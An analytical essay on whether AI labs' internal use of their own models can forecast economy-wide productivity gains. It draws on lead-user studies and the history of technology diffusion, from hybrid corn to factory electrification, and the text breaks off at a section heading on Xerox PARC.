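# Can AI labs' own use of AI forecast gains across the wider economy?

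## What it would mean for a lab's experience to forecast everyone else's

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their employees also use those models at work, to write code, review contracts and sort email, and often get the newest ones early. Since late 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have published studies of this internal use, partly on the theory that what happens in their offices will later happen elsewhere. If the theory holds, it is useful because evidence on the whole economy comes in slowly, while a lab can look at its own records today.

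### The claim and its caveats

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and suggested that their experience might be "an instructive harbinger of broader societal transformation". *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) said that the company "could be a leading indicator" of how AI will change the organisation of work, hiring and the demand for labour across the economy. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) makes the strongest claim. It describes the spread through the company's departments of Codex, an agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human input). OpenAI thinks its own pattern of use is "likely to be what the future of work looks like".

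"Leading indicator" is a stronger term than "harbinger". Economists use it for a data series that changes direction before the economy does, and they trust such a series because it has done so several times. Building permits, for example, tend to fall before a recession. No frontier lab's experience has that kind of record yet, so calling it a leading indicator is still a hypothesis.

Anthropic warned that the findings of the 2025 study "likely don't generalize to other organizations or contexts right now". The company has many early adopters on its staff, and its engineers get cutting-edge tools before others do. Its experience could still forecast that of other firms, since a firm ahead of the rest will differ from them at first. A mismatch between Anthropic and the average firm today is therefore not evidence for or against the forecast. To judge it, one has to wait and see whether the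 average firm follows, or find some other reason to expect that it will.

OpenAI also does not present its internal data as representative of typical enterprises, as Virtualization Review (2026) noted, and when it introduced a series about its in-house tools, it called them "illustrative examples". Every number comes from a company that sells the product, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the October study, shortly before an expected stock market listing. The figures may still be accurate, but the labs choose which ones outsiders see.

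Growth forecasts can differ greatly depending on whether a lab's experience with AI is assumed to carry over to the wider economy. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26% of US adults who use AI at work said the tasks AI suits best take a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. According to a Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), Anthropic's economic model gives median US growth in 2030 of 5.4% using the public's answers and 17.1% using the staff's, and beliefs about time savings account for the largest part of the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who worked on both of the October 2026 studies, had written that summer that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market so far.

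### Uplift: speed, volume and value

Uplift is how much more a person or group achieves with AI than the same person or group would achieve without it. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same people over the same period both with and without AI. Comparing this year's output with last year's doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because other things change too. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the employment study, points out that Anthropic tripled in size within a year and its revenue surged. Either change could affect output per head on its own.

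"Achieves" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to speed, volume or value. Suppose a housing association's secretary takes 30 minutes to answer a tenant's letter by hand, but ten minutes when she has an AI draft to correct. Her speed has tripled. She used to write ten replies a week in five hours and now writes 15 in two and a half, so her volume has risen by half. The value of the change depends on what the replies do for tenants. If the five extra replies settle complaints that used to go unanswered, the association has gained something. If nobody reads them, or if one quotes the wrong rent and takes her an afternoon to sort out, it has gained little or even lost.

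The labs mostly measure speed and volume. Anthropic's engineers reported spending slightly less time on each type of task and producing considerably more. According to Park, Wilmers and colleagues counted things such as code changes, contracts, closed deals and processed invoices. OpenAI often counts tokens, the fragments of text a model produces. Tokens measure how much work the model did, which is even further from anything a customer would pay for. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the employment study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

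The volume of AI-assisted work is most misleading as a measure of value when the work would not otherwise have been done. Anthropic's engineers said this was true of more than a quarter of their AI-assisted work. If nobody thought a dashboard was worth the day it would take to build by hand, an AI that builds it in ten minutes has produced something worth less than a day's work, even though it appears to have saved almost a full day. The exception is work that people badly wanted but lacked the skill to do, which included some of the engineers' new projects.

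### What, when and how much

A forecast based on a lab's experience can cover what other people will use AI for, when they will do so, and how much they will gain.

Labs' experience seems best suited to forecasting what others will use AI for. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers described taking on work outside their specialism, such as back-end programmers building user interfaces. A year later, OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from US ChatGPT users and classed 16.8% of the work-related ones as tasks that belong to another occupation. This fits the pattern at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the habit spread. There is no earlier measurement to compare it with, and salespeople, for example, may have been asking chatbots about contract clauses all along.

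Forecasting when a change will reach the wider economy requires observing it both inside the lab and outside, and having some reason to think the lag between the two will stay the same. OpenAI's average engineer had moved most of their AI use to Codex by December 2025, and its legal, finance and recruiting staff followed around April 2026. That lag of about four months occurred inside one company, which makes the tool and gives all its staff easy access to it. A hospital with a procurement office and a privacy officer will have a different lag, and OpenAI's lag is not enough to estimate it.

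Forecasting the size of the gain requires the most information from a source, because the size depends on what people do with AI, how many of them do it by a given date, and how productive they were before.

The same source can be good on one of these and useless on another. A law firm that studies OpenAI's legal department might well learn which documents its own lawyers will hand to agents first, but next to nothing about when. Any figure for the department's gain would describe lawyers whose only client makes the software. A survey of firms' spending plans may predict the timing of adoption quite well without showing how anyone will use the product. The labs' own statements are mostly about the kind of change. Wilmers and colleagues name the organisation of work, hiring and labour demand, but give no year or percentage, so readers tend to supply their own.

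### From a lab's gain to an economy's

Six links connect the two: access to the model, adoption, skill, task mix, complementary investment, and the passage from saved time to output.

A lab's experience is a poor forecast for outsiders who get the model late, can't afford it, or get a weaker version than the one behind the lab's figure. Outsiders can also have better models than the lab had when it measured its gains. The best models available to the engineers in Anthropic's 2025 survey were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. A firm adopting AI now starts with a much stronger model, so the survey's figure may be too low for that firm.

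Adoption fails when people who have the tool keep working as before. Nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees use Codex, up from roughly 40% in August 2025, according to The Next Web. Other workplaces are far below that. Anthropic's economists found that in computer and mathematical occupations, the closest to the labs' own, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but people used Claude for only 33%, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. Some of the gap may be due to people using rival products, which Claude's records don't cover.

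The skill link fails when users can't tell a good result from a bad one. One of Anthropic's security engineers described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior might propose. It took experience to see the problem. Someone without that experience would have accepted the solution and finished sooner, but with a worse result.

How much time AI saves a worker depends on how much of their week goes to tasks it speeds up. If AI cuts the time for certain tasks to a quarter, an engineer who spends 60% of the week on them saves 45% of the week. A shop manager who spends 10% of the week on them saves only 7.5%, even with the same model and the same skill. A forecaster who applied the engineer's 45% to the manager would overstate the manager's savings sixfold.

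Complementary investment means the training, reorganisation and supporting systems that a firm needs before a new technology pays off. Anthropic, as Wilmers and colleagues put it, "has thoroughly molded its workflows around AI". Its customers are still adapting theirs. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude and heard that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. In its report on enterprise AI in 2025, OpenAI says that much of the economic value of steam engines and semiconductors came after firms had turned the underlying capability into uses at scale. A lab's gains therefore don't forecast those of a firm that buys the software and changes nothing else.

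Then the saved time has to turn into output, but it may instead go into checking the AI's work or into nothing in particular. Anthropic could not tell from its 2025 data where its engineers' saved time went. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that by the following autumn, human attention was the scarce resource at the company, and agents sat idle until somebody answered them. Errors also reduce the gains. Anthropic roughly halved an earlier productivity forecast after analysing how often Claude fails on complex tasks, according to The Decoder, which also cites a study of 25,000 Danish workers that found no measurable change in wages or working hours despite high AI use. Wages and hours don't measure output, so employers or customers may still have gained. But the Danish result suggests that saved time does not by itself lead to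 higher pay or shorter days.

Some invented numbers give a feel for how the links combine. Let AI save 30% of working hours at a lab. Elsewhere, let 60% of workers have the tools and use them. Let them save two thirds as much time on a suitable task, because they are less practised, and let suitable tasks fill half as large a share of their week. Finally, let their firms turn half of the freed time into output that somebody wants:

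30% × 0.6 × 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

None of these assumptions is extreme, but together they remove nine tenths of the gain. Raising each of the four factors by a quarter more than doubles the result, to about 7%. In practice the factors probably move together, since a firm that reorganises around AI also trains its people and gets more of them to use it. Some factors may also be above one. A novice may gain more from AI than an expert who was already fast, in which case the lab's figure understates the novice's gain.

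### The average user and the most capable few

A forecast of economic growth needs the average gain across everyone, including people who never use the software. Other questions depend on only a few people. According to Bot Mutiny, the employment study raises the possibility of start-ups in which a single human founder directs swarms of agents and takes in billions. Very few such founders would be enough to prove it right. Questions about misuse uplift, the help that AI gives to someone trying to cause harm, also depend on a few people.

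Estimating an average requires a sample that resembles the population, and a lab's staff doesn't resemble the wider workforce. But one well-documented case is enough to show that a gain is possible, even if a thousand ordinary users gained nothing. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, the mean reported productivity gain was 50%, while 14% of respondents, the "power users", said they had more than doubled their productivity. A growth forecast based on the power users would be too high, while the mean would understate what a determined expert could do.

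A few extreme gains can also account for most of the average. Suppose that 1% of workers become ten times as productive and everyone else gains 5%. The typical worker gains 5%, but the mean gain is about 14%, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the 1%. A random survey of 132 people would include about one of these workers on average, and about one in four such surveys would include none.

Usage records won't reliably identify the people who achieve the most with AI. OpenAI's internal users at the 99th percentile of usage run more than 60 hours of agent work a day by keeping many agents going at once. *From assistance to execution* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, among the company's business customers, the top tenth of firms by usage generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms. Both figures measure consumption, and a heavy user may just be a wasteful one. Finding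 the upper limit of what people can achieve requires giving capable people strong models, time and a reason to try, then seeing how far they get. A lab does something close to this every working day in software, so its best engineers are decent evidence of what AI makes possible there. In medicine, law or biology, the most capable users probably work elsewhere, and the best result from a lab's own staff may fall well short of theirs.

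## Studies of lead users: what early users have been shown to predict

Manufacturers face a similar forecasting problem. They want to know what their customers will need in a few years, but most customers can't tell them because they don't have those needs yet. In *Lead Users* (1986), the management scholar Eric von Hippel proposed asking the few customers who already have them.

Von Hippel defined lead users as those who face needs that will become general in a market, but face them "months or years before the bulk of that marketplace encounters them". They must also stand to benefit significantly from a solution.

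Being early matters because people are bad at imagining needs and uses they have no experience of. In psychologists' experiments, people who had seen an object used in a familiar way found it hard to think of a new use for it. The expected benefit matters because it gives users a reason to build something themselves, so they may have a working solution as well as a need. A user can meet one condition without the other. *Finding commercially attractive user innovations* (Franke, von Hippel and Schreier, 2005) gives the example of the film studio Pixar and a hobbyist who makes animated films. Both may be at the leading edge in video editing, but Pixar would gain far more from better software.

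The definition of a lead user depends on whether a need "will be general", so nobody can confirm that someone is a lead user until the rest of the market has caught up. Anyone who calls lab staff lead users is therefore assuming that other workplaces will come to share their needs, which is a large part of what the labs want their experience to show.

### The method and its first test

Urban and von Hippel (1988), in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, turned the definition into a procedure with four steps:

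1. Choose an important trend, and find measures of how far along it a user is and how much the user would benefit from a solution. Benefit is hard to observe, so the analyst looks at whether users have built or modified products, whether they are unhappy with what is on sale, and how early they adopted the technology.
2. Survey the market and pick out the group that scores high on both.
3. Bring some of these people together to design a product concept.
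4. Show the concept to ordinary users and see whether they want it.

The fourth step is necessary because early adopters usually differ from later ones. Without it, the manufacturer learns only what lead users want.

Urban and von Hippel tried the procedure on software for designing printed circuit boards, which hold and connect the chips in electronic products. Expert engineers identified density as the trend. Fitting more components onto a board makes the product cheaper, smaller and faster, and density had been rising for years. Of the 136 people who answered the survey, 38 formed a distinct group who designed denser boards and were less satisfied with commercial software. In this group, 87% had built their own design system, compared with 1% of the other respondents. Suppliers had said such systems would be rare because they cost so much to develop.

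Experts from five lead-user firms then specified the best system that current technology allowed. They could include only features that at least one of them already used, a rule meant to keep out wishful thinking. Users compared a one-page description of this concept with their own current system, the best commercial system and a special-purpose system for curved boards. The lead users' concept was the first choice of 78.6% of them. At a price of $150,000, they estimated a 52% chance that they would buy it, compared with 20% for the best commercial system. They still preferred it when it was priced at twice as much as the commercial system.

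Ordinary users liked it almost as much as lead users did. It was the first choice of 92% of the lead users and 81% of the others, although these groups had only 17 and 43 members. (The overall share is lower than either, so the split must leave some respondents out. Von Hippel (2005), in *Application*, gives a larger sample of 173 users and a share of over 80%.)

This is good evidence that other users shared the lead users' needs. It is weaker evidence that lead users are better than other people at designing products, because Urban and von Hippel did not ask ordinary users to design a rival concept. They said they had assumed lead users would do better. The users were also choosing between descriptions, since nobody had built the system.

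A lead user designed the curved-board system to fit odd-shaped spaces, such as the inside of a telephone handset. Urban and von Hippel suspected that few others would need it and included it to identify respondents who say yes to anything new. Only 6.5% of respondents ranked it first. A lead user's solution can therefore be excellent for its inventor but of little use to most of the market.

### The natural experiment at 3M

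The best-known figures come from 3M, the American manufacturer. In *Performance assessment of the lead user idea-generation process for new product development*, Lilien, Morrison and colleagues (2002) compared lead-user projects there with ordinary projects that the same divisions ran at about the same time.

3M's lead-user teams searched more widely than the circuit-board researchers had. They asked each lead user to name someone more expert, and followed these referrals out of the target market into fields with a more extreme version of the same need. Von Hippel illustrates this with antilock brakes. Aircraft are heavier than cars and land at higher speeds, so aerospace engineers had to solve skidding first, and car makers adapted their solution. The ordinary teams at 3M relied on sources such as focus groups, customer panels and purchased market data.

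Five divisions had completed seven lead-user projects and funded the concepts from five of them. The same divisions had funded 42 concepts from ordinary projects.

| | Lead-user concepts (5) | Ordinary concepts (42) |
|---|---|---|
| Projected annual sales in year five | $146 million | $18 million |
| Projected market share in year five | 68% | 33% |
| Novelty compared with competitors (out of 10) | 9.6 | 6.8 |
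| Estimated probability of success | 80% | 66% |
| Expected operating profit | 22% | 24% |
| Concepts for a major new product line | 5 | 1 |

The differences in profit and probability of success were not statistically significant. The difference in sales was significant, but the sales figures were 3M's own projections. To check these projections, the researchers compared earlier 3M forecasts with actual sales. Those forecasts ranged from 30% too high to 13% too low, and the researchers cut all the projections by 25% to be cautious.

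A uniform cut, though, leaves the ratio between the two groups at about eight to one. Extra optimism about the lead-user concepts would change it, and is plausible because forecasters have less to go on when a product is unlike anything on sale. But that optimism would have to be far greater than any error in 3M's records to explain the whole difference. Because the table gives forecasts rather than sales, I read it as showing only that 3M expected much more from these ideas.

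3M did not assign projects to the two methods at random, so Lilien and colleagues looked for other explanations. They checked whether the lead-user teams had more capable or more motivated staff, had better opportunities, or had been spurred on by extra attention or faith in the method. In one division, they also compared team members' formal performance goals. They found no major differences. Much of this evidence comes from what people at 3M told them, and two of the researchers had a stake in the method because von Hippel had proposed it and Mary Sonnack, a 3M scientist, had helped turn it into an industrial process. The comparison also leaves out every concept that 3M declined to fund.

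The researchers also compared the five lead-user product lines with 16 major lines that the same divisions had launched since 1950. Forecast sales for the five lead-user lines were $146 million a year, against $62 million for the older lines, but the figures for 14 of the older lines were actual sales.

### Which condition does the predicting

Franke and colleagues tested the two conditions separately on kitesurfers, who ride a board pulled by a large kite. The sport was moving towards higher, longer and more difficult jumps, so a rider's own jumps showed how far ahead of the trend that rider was. The researchers measured expected benefit by asking how often riders had problems that the equipment on sale could not solve.

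They received 456 replies through 15 online communities. About 140 riders said they had thought of an improvement to the equipment, and 88 of them described one well enough for six industry experts to assess. The experts rated how original each idea was, how useful it would be and how many people would buy it. Twenty-six ideas counted as highly attractive, which meant that at least four of the six experts called the idea outstanding.

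Riders who expected a large benefit or were ahead of the trend were more likely to have come up with an idea. Riders who were ahead of the trend or knew people who could help with equipment tended to have better ideas, but expecting a large benefit was not linked to better ideas.

The experts' ratings are weak evidence for this. Their agreement about which ideas were outstanding was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. Noise of this kind usually hides a relationship rather than creating one, so the effect of being ahead is probably real. But the six experts were guessing at sales, and they disagreed too much for all of them to have guessed well.

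### How often the rest of the market doesn't follow

Von Hippel's early work found that users had developed 82% of the commercial scientific instruments studied, but it started from successful products and looked back. A forecaster has to start from what users are doing now, and the odds are worse. Franke and colleagues cite a study of mountain bikers in which evaluators thought that many riders would adopt 31% of the users' innovations if someone produced them. In another study, of surgeons at German university clinics, 48% of the innovations had become commercial products or were going to. The remaining innovations, just over half in surgery and over two thirds in cycling, looked too specialised or otherwise unsuitable for a wider market, though not all of these inventors would have met both of von Hippel's conditions.

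Hoffman, Kopalle and Novak (2010) challenged the choice of lead users by looking instead for consumers with an "emergent nature", a talent for imagining how an idea could develop to suit the mainstream. In home delivery and oral care, mainstream consumers found these people's concepts more appealing and useful than those of lead users. Hamdi-Kidar, Keinz and colleagues have since critically re-examined that claim in *Comparing Lead Users to Emergent-nature Consumers as Sources of Innovation*. Von Hippel had proposed lead users for fast-changing fields, a description that fits AI better than oral care. Still, the result suggests that people who solve their own problems may not have considered what others need.

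Few studies have tracked lead-user ideas through to sales. Von Hippel reports that Hilti, a maker of construction equipment, had a major commercial success with pipe hangers based on a lead-user concept, but gives no figures.

The method has also failed to last in firms where it worked. Olson and Bakke (2001), in *Implementing the lead user method in a high technology firm*, followed Cinet, a Norwegian IT company that used the method for desktop computers and groupware. Most of the ideas that went into the next generation of products came from lead users, yet Cinet later dropped the method. Two other companies meant to continue after successful pilots but didn't. Staff had left, the work took a lot of time, and the know-how was hard to pass on. These cases show that a firm may drop a new practice even when it works, though they don't count against the lead users' ideas. Forecasts based on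 the labs' experience often have to assume that firms will keep such practices up.

### Kind, date and size

Together, the studies support using lead users to forecast the kinds of needs and solutions that will matter. People who are ahead on a real trend tend to have needs that others will share, and some of their solutions will appeal to ordinary users. The evidence is strongest where researchers also asked ordinary users.

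None of the studies tested a forecast of when the rest of the market would catch up with lead users, and no one measured how long that took. The definition of lead users gives the lead time only as "months or years". Urban and von Hippel asked whether people would buy a system now. The kitesurfing experts estimated demand "today" and "in the future". At 3M, year five meant five years after launch, and 3M would decide when to launch.

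The researchers also did not measure how much users gained, only their preferences, expert ratings and the seller's expected revenue. A circuit-board designer who prefers the new system might save an hour a month with it or a day a week, and would give the same answer in either case. Gains may also differ between lead users and others. Lead users were less inclined to switch to any of the new systems, partly because many were content with the ones they had built.

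The newest measure of lead users doesn't fill these gaps. Paulus, Jordanow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Lead Userness*, reviewed 41 earlier articles and found that researchers had measured the concept inconsistently. They developed a questionnaire of 30 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Half concern being ahead of the trend: having ideas early, getting information early, and having modified products before similar features became common. The other half concern expected benefit: problems with existing products, needs that nothing on the market meets, and the rewards of a solution. In a test with smartphones, e-bikes and refrigerators, consumers were willing to pay more for concepts from the lead users the questionnaire identified than for those from regular consumers. Willingness to pay is closer to a measure of value than a ranking is, but the test covered only concepts and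 didn't record what anyone gained by using them.

Paulus and colleagues also treat lead-user status as temporary and specific to a field. An engineer who was a lead user of coding agents in 2025 may not be one today, and may never have been one in any other field.

### Lab staff against the two conditions

Early adoption is a sign of expected benefit only when people choose it and bear the cost. This complicates the case for lab staff, who seem to meet the benefit condition easily because they build their own tools, adopt them before anyone else, and in many cases do work that the tools speed up a great deal. A recruiter at OpenAI has Codex early because she works there, whereas a recruiter at a shipping company who paid for an agent from her own budget in the same month would be showing a much stronger need. Heavy use at a lab is also ambiguous, because the employer sells the product and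 has a strong reason to encourage its use.

This weakness may not matter much for a forecast, because expected benefit did not predict whether the kitesurfers' ideas were good. The forecast depends on whether lab staff are ahead on needs that other people will later have, and that varies by need.

Some of the labs' needs look likely to spread. Like Anthropic today, any firm that runs many agents will need a way to decide which one a human should look at first. Software companies will also have to review more code than their engineers can read. Other needs will probably stay within the labs. Few workplaces will have to find out why a training run failed or compare two unreleased versions of a model.

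Other users also have needs that lab staff hardly share. A hospital has to connect an agent to an old records system, and a small accountancy practice has to watch what each task costs. These needs may well determine how the hospital and the accountants end up using AI, but the lab's experience won't reveal them, however far ahead its staff are.

### When the users also make the product

Most lead users in the studies above were outside the company that wanted to learn from them. The electronics firms that built their own design software did so to make circuit boards. Von Hippel notes that lead users typically have no reason to influence or mislead a manufacturer. His example is Tim Berners-Lee, who developed the World Wide Web for use at CERN, the physics laboratory, without worrying about whose business it would disrupt. Lab staff, however, have a stake in the product. They can still be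 lead users, since researchers have found lead users among firms' own employees, but their stake changes what can be inferred from their behaviour.

Paulus and colleagues say that lead users anticipate the market unintentionally, by solving their own problems. An OpenAI employee who tries Codex on a contract may be doing the same. But she may also know that the company hopes to sell Codex to law firms, and then her experiment would reflect the sales plan as well as her own need.

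Lab staff can also shape the product to suit themselves, because they make it. Franke and colleagues suggest that users ahead of a trend innovate partly because no manufacturer yet offers what they want. At a lab, these users work for the manufacturer, so an engineer who finds the agent's interface annoying can ask for a better one or write it. Staff therefore get a tool that fits their work unusually well, which is a reason to expect smaller gains elsewhere. But their preferences also shape the version everyone else receives. If engineers at a lab like to supervise ten agents from one screen, customers will get that screen too, and some will work that way because the product makes it easy. A lab's forecast of how others will use AI can therefore come true partly because the lab designs the tool.

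The choice of trend is harder to settle. Urban and von Hippel could show that circuit-board density had risen for years and that every manufacturer gained from it. Lab staff are ahead in handing longer tasks to more agents. Other software companies have much the same reasons to do this, but a primary school or a care home may not. Urban and von Hippel admitted that choosing the trend was a matter of judgement, and advised analysts in doubt to try several and see whether the same users lead on each. Lab staff probably wouldn't, since a start-up with little money is more likely to lead on keeping costs down, and a bank is more likely to lead on proving to a regulator that an answer is right.

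For workplaces that differ a lot from a lab, antilock brakes may be the better comparison. Car makers learned from aircraft that a machine could control skidding better than a driver pumping the pedal, but they could not have worked out a car's stopping distance from an airliner's.

The labs could find out more by carrying out the fourth step of the method. Anthropic, for example, could describe several ways of closing the monthly books to a few hundred accountants, including one from its own finance department, and ask which they would choose. By Urban and von Hippel's reasoning, the lab's way will probably spread if accountants judge the options by the same criteria as the lab's staff and those with the most experience of AI like it best. If even the experienced accountants are lukewarm or split, it is less likely to spread.

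## How earlier technologies spread from their first users

Studies of lead users leave out how long the rest of the market takes to catch up. Research on diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population, covers this timing better. Economists and sociologists have tracked seeds, drugs and machines from their first users to their last, and have tried to explain why some places adopt them faster than others.

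### From the first adopters to the last

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers sorted people by when they adopt something new. The first 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% are early adopters, the early and late majorities make up 34% each, and the last 16% are laggards. Agricultural researchers had already noticed that the innovators among farmers tended to have bigger farms, more education and more money than their neighbours, and to take more risks. First users therefore often differ from later ones in ways that affect how much they gain.

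Rogers's percentages are shares of the people who eventually adopt a product, so somebody watching the first thousand buyers can't tell whether they are the first 2.5% of a big market or half of a small one.

The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed 259 Iowa farmers about hybrid seed corn for a study published in 1943. As Beck recounts in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, farmers first heard about the seed from dealers and salesmen, but their neighbours influenced whether they planted it. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass put both kinds of influence into one equation. If F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, then the share of the remaining ones who adopt per year is:

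p + qF(t)

The coefficient p stands for advertising and other outside influences, which affect people whether or not anyone else has adopted the technology. The coefficient q stands for imitation, whose effect grows as more people adopt.

The average values for products that researchers have studied are about p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. With these values, the adoption rate is 3% a year at launch, when nobody has adopted. Once a fifth of the market has adopted, the rate is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.2, or 10.6% a year of those who are left. The rate keeps rising, but it applies to fewer and fewer people, so new adoptions peak after ln(q/p) / (p + q) = ln(12.67) / 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years, when 46% of the market has adopted. A chart of total adopters over time looks like a stretched S.

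The equation gives shares of the eventual market, so a forecaster also needs the size of that market, and early sales hardly reveal it. Compare the market above, with 1,000 eventual adopters, with one that has 2,000 eventual adopters, p = 0.015 and q = 0.355:

| Years since launch | Adopters, market of 1,000 | Adopters, market of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 85 | 85 |
| 3 | 150 | 152 |
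| 5 | 331 | 357 |
| 10 | 813 | 1,231 |
| 20 | 996 | 1,970 |

At launch, both markets gain 30 adopters a year, because the larger one has twice as many people and half the p. Their adoption numbers diverge only when the smaller market starts to run out of people who haven't adopted. A survey with ordinary sampling error could not distinguish the two markets in year three. They might still be hard to distinguish in year five, about a year before new adoption peaks in the smaller market.

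Data from inside a lab are even less help in predicting what share of people will eventually adopt a tool. That share is close to 100% for Codex at OpenAI, but it may be very different for dentists. OpenAI's p and q probably don't carry over either, because the company promotes the tool to its own staff, who can also watch a colleague use it at the next desk.

### Hybrid corn and local profit

The economist Zvi Griliches studied why hybrid corn spread differently from place to place. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he fitted S-shaped curves to the share of corn acreage that farmers planted with hybrid seed, by state and by smaller district. He described each area's curve by its starting date, speed and ceiling. In a shorter account, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he attributed differences in all three largely to profit.

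Farmers in parts of Iowa and northern Illinois were planting a tenth of their corn with hybrids by 1936. Parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948, largely because hardly any good hybrids for the South existed before the mid-1940s. Breeders had to develop strains for each locality, partly because growing seasons differ in length. Seed companies started where they expected to earn the most, so commercial production began in the Corn Belt, where the customers were, even though the major breakthrough came in Connecticut.

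Hybrid corn spread faster where farmers stood to gain more from it. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than older varieties almost everywhere, but the same percentage adds more bushels on good land. A 15% improvement adds 7.5 bushels an acre where the usual yield is 50 bushels, and three where it is 20. If the farm on better land has 100 acres of corn and the other has 20, their extra harvests are 750 and 60 bushels. Griliches suggested that farmers also notice a large advantage sooner. Even in Iowa, almost no farmer planted hybrids on all their corn land the first time they tried them.

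By 1959, close to 100% of the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, the share had levelled off at about 30 to 60%, because yields were so low and erratic that hybrid seed paid for itself only on better or irrigated land.

Sociologists had explained adoption by education, personality and social standing. Griliches could not explain the differences between states with indexes of living standards, though he admitted that "poor people and poor corn are very closely correlated" in the United States. Farmers on the western fringe of the Corn Belt adopted slowly even though he did not consider them poor, which helps to separate the effect of poor corn from that of poverty. He accepted that personal traits might explain which individuals adopt first.

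A forecaster who knew only Iowa's experience with hybrid corn in 1936 could have roughly predicted the percentage gain in yield for the whole country. But they would have predicted adoption about 12 years too early in parts of Alabama and far too high a final level of adoption in western Kansas. With AI, even the percentage gain is unlikely to be as similar across users, because a corn plant does much the same thing in every field, while an agent might draft a contract in one office and reconcile invoices in another.

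The product also changed while it spread. Looking back on this work, Griliches named the hybrids' rising relative yields and falling price as major drivers of their spread. Late adopters bought better seed for less money, so the earliest farmers' returns were not a fixed level that everyone else slowly approached.

### Electric motors in old factories

Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet at the turn of the century, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories. Devine (1983) calculated that steam engines supplied around 80%. Electric motors supplied about 78% by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

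In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David tried to explain why factories took so long to gain from electric power. Economists at the time were puzzled that computers had not raised productivity. An article on History News Network describes the factories David had in mind. One huge steam engine drove the whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked their workshops on several floors around it. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the belts gained fairly little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange the building to suit the flow of work and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This change required a new building, or at least gutting the old one, and many owners still had a working steam factory.

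Anthropic resembles a new factory more than an old one, because it has grown so fast that many of its staff have known only its AI-based workflows. A hospital is more like an old steam-powered factory, since it has to change a system that is already running and can't close while it does so.

The 45-year delay should not be treated as normal. *Computer And Dynamo* (David, 1989), an earlier and longer version of the argument, stressed that such a transition depends on particular circumstances and on people's earlier choices. American factories electrified fastest in the 1920s, when management methods and labour markets were also changing.

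Reorganisation also distorts the productivity figures. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that firms adopting a general-purpose technology invest heavily in things that statisticians don't count, such as new procedures and trained staff. Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million of output a year, then takes ten of them off their usual work to reorganise how the others work. Output falls to $9 million, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the ten are building something valuable. If the firm then produces $12 million with the same staff, its productivity is 20% higher than at the start, but 33% higher than in the year of the dip.

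The effect was large for computers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment linked to hardware and software would make US productivity in 2017 almost 16% higher than the official figure. Someone comparing a lab with an ordinary firm therefore has to know where each is on the curve. A firm that copies the lab's methods may look less productive for a year or two, and giving up then would be a mistake if the methods work.

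### Early arrival, light use

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's first use and its use by a given group, and intensity of use is how much the adopters use it. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri measured both for 25 technologies over two centuries in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). They found that poor countries' lags behind rich ones had shrunk, but differences in intensity had grown. In their model, the two changes together account for about 80% of the widening income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

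If AI follows this pattern, the date it arrives will be a poor guide to its effects. A government office and a bank might both get a new model in the week a lab releases it, but five years later the bank could be using it for most of its paperwork while the office uses it to tidy up emails. A forecast that treats both as adopters would misjudge their gains even if it predicted the adoption date correctly.

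Something similar has happened among companies. *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), by the OECD economists Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry with the others. During the 2000s, output per worker rose by roughly 3% a year at the leading firms and by about half a percent elsewhere. The gap widened even though copying a method is usually easier than inventing it. It remained after the economists adjusted for investment in equipment and for high prices, which can also raise revenue per worker.

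The study shows that the gap between leading firms and the rest can grow for a decade. The firms in the leading group changed over time, so the study doesn't rule out a particular follower catching up. Forecasters who apply a lab's gains to everyone after a fixed delay are assuming that the gap will close.

### The Alto at Xerox PARC

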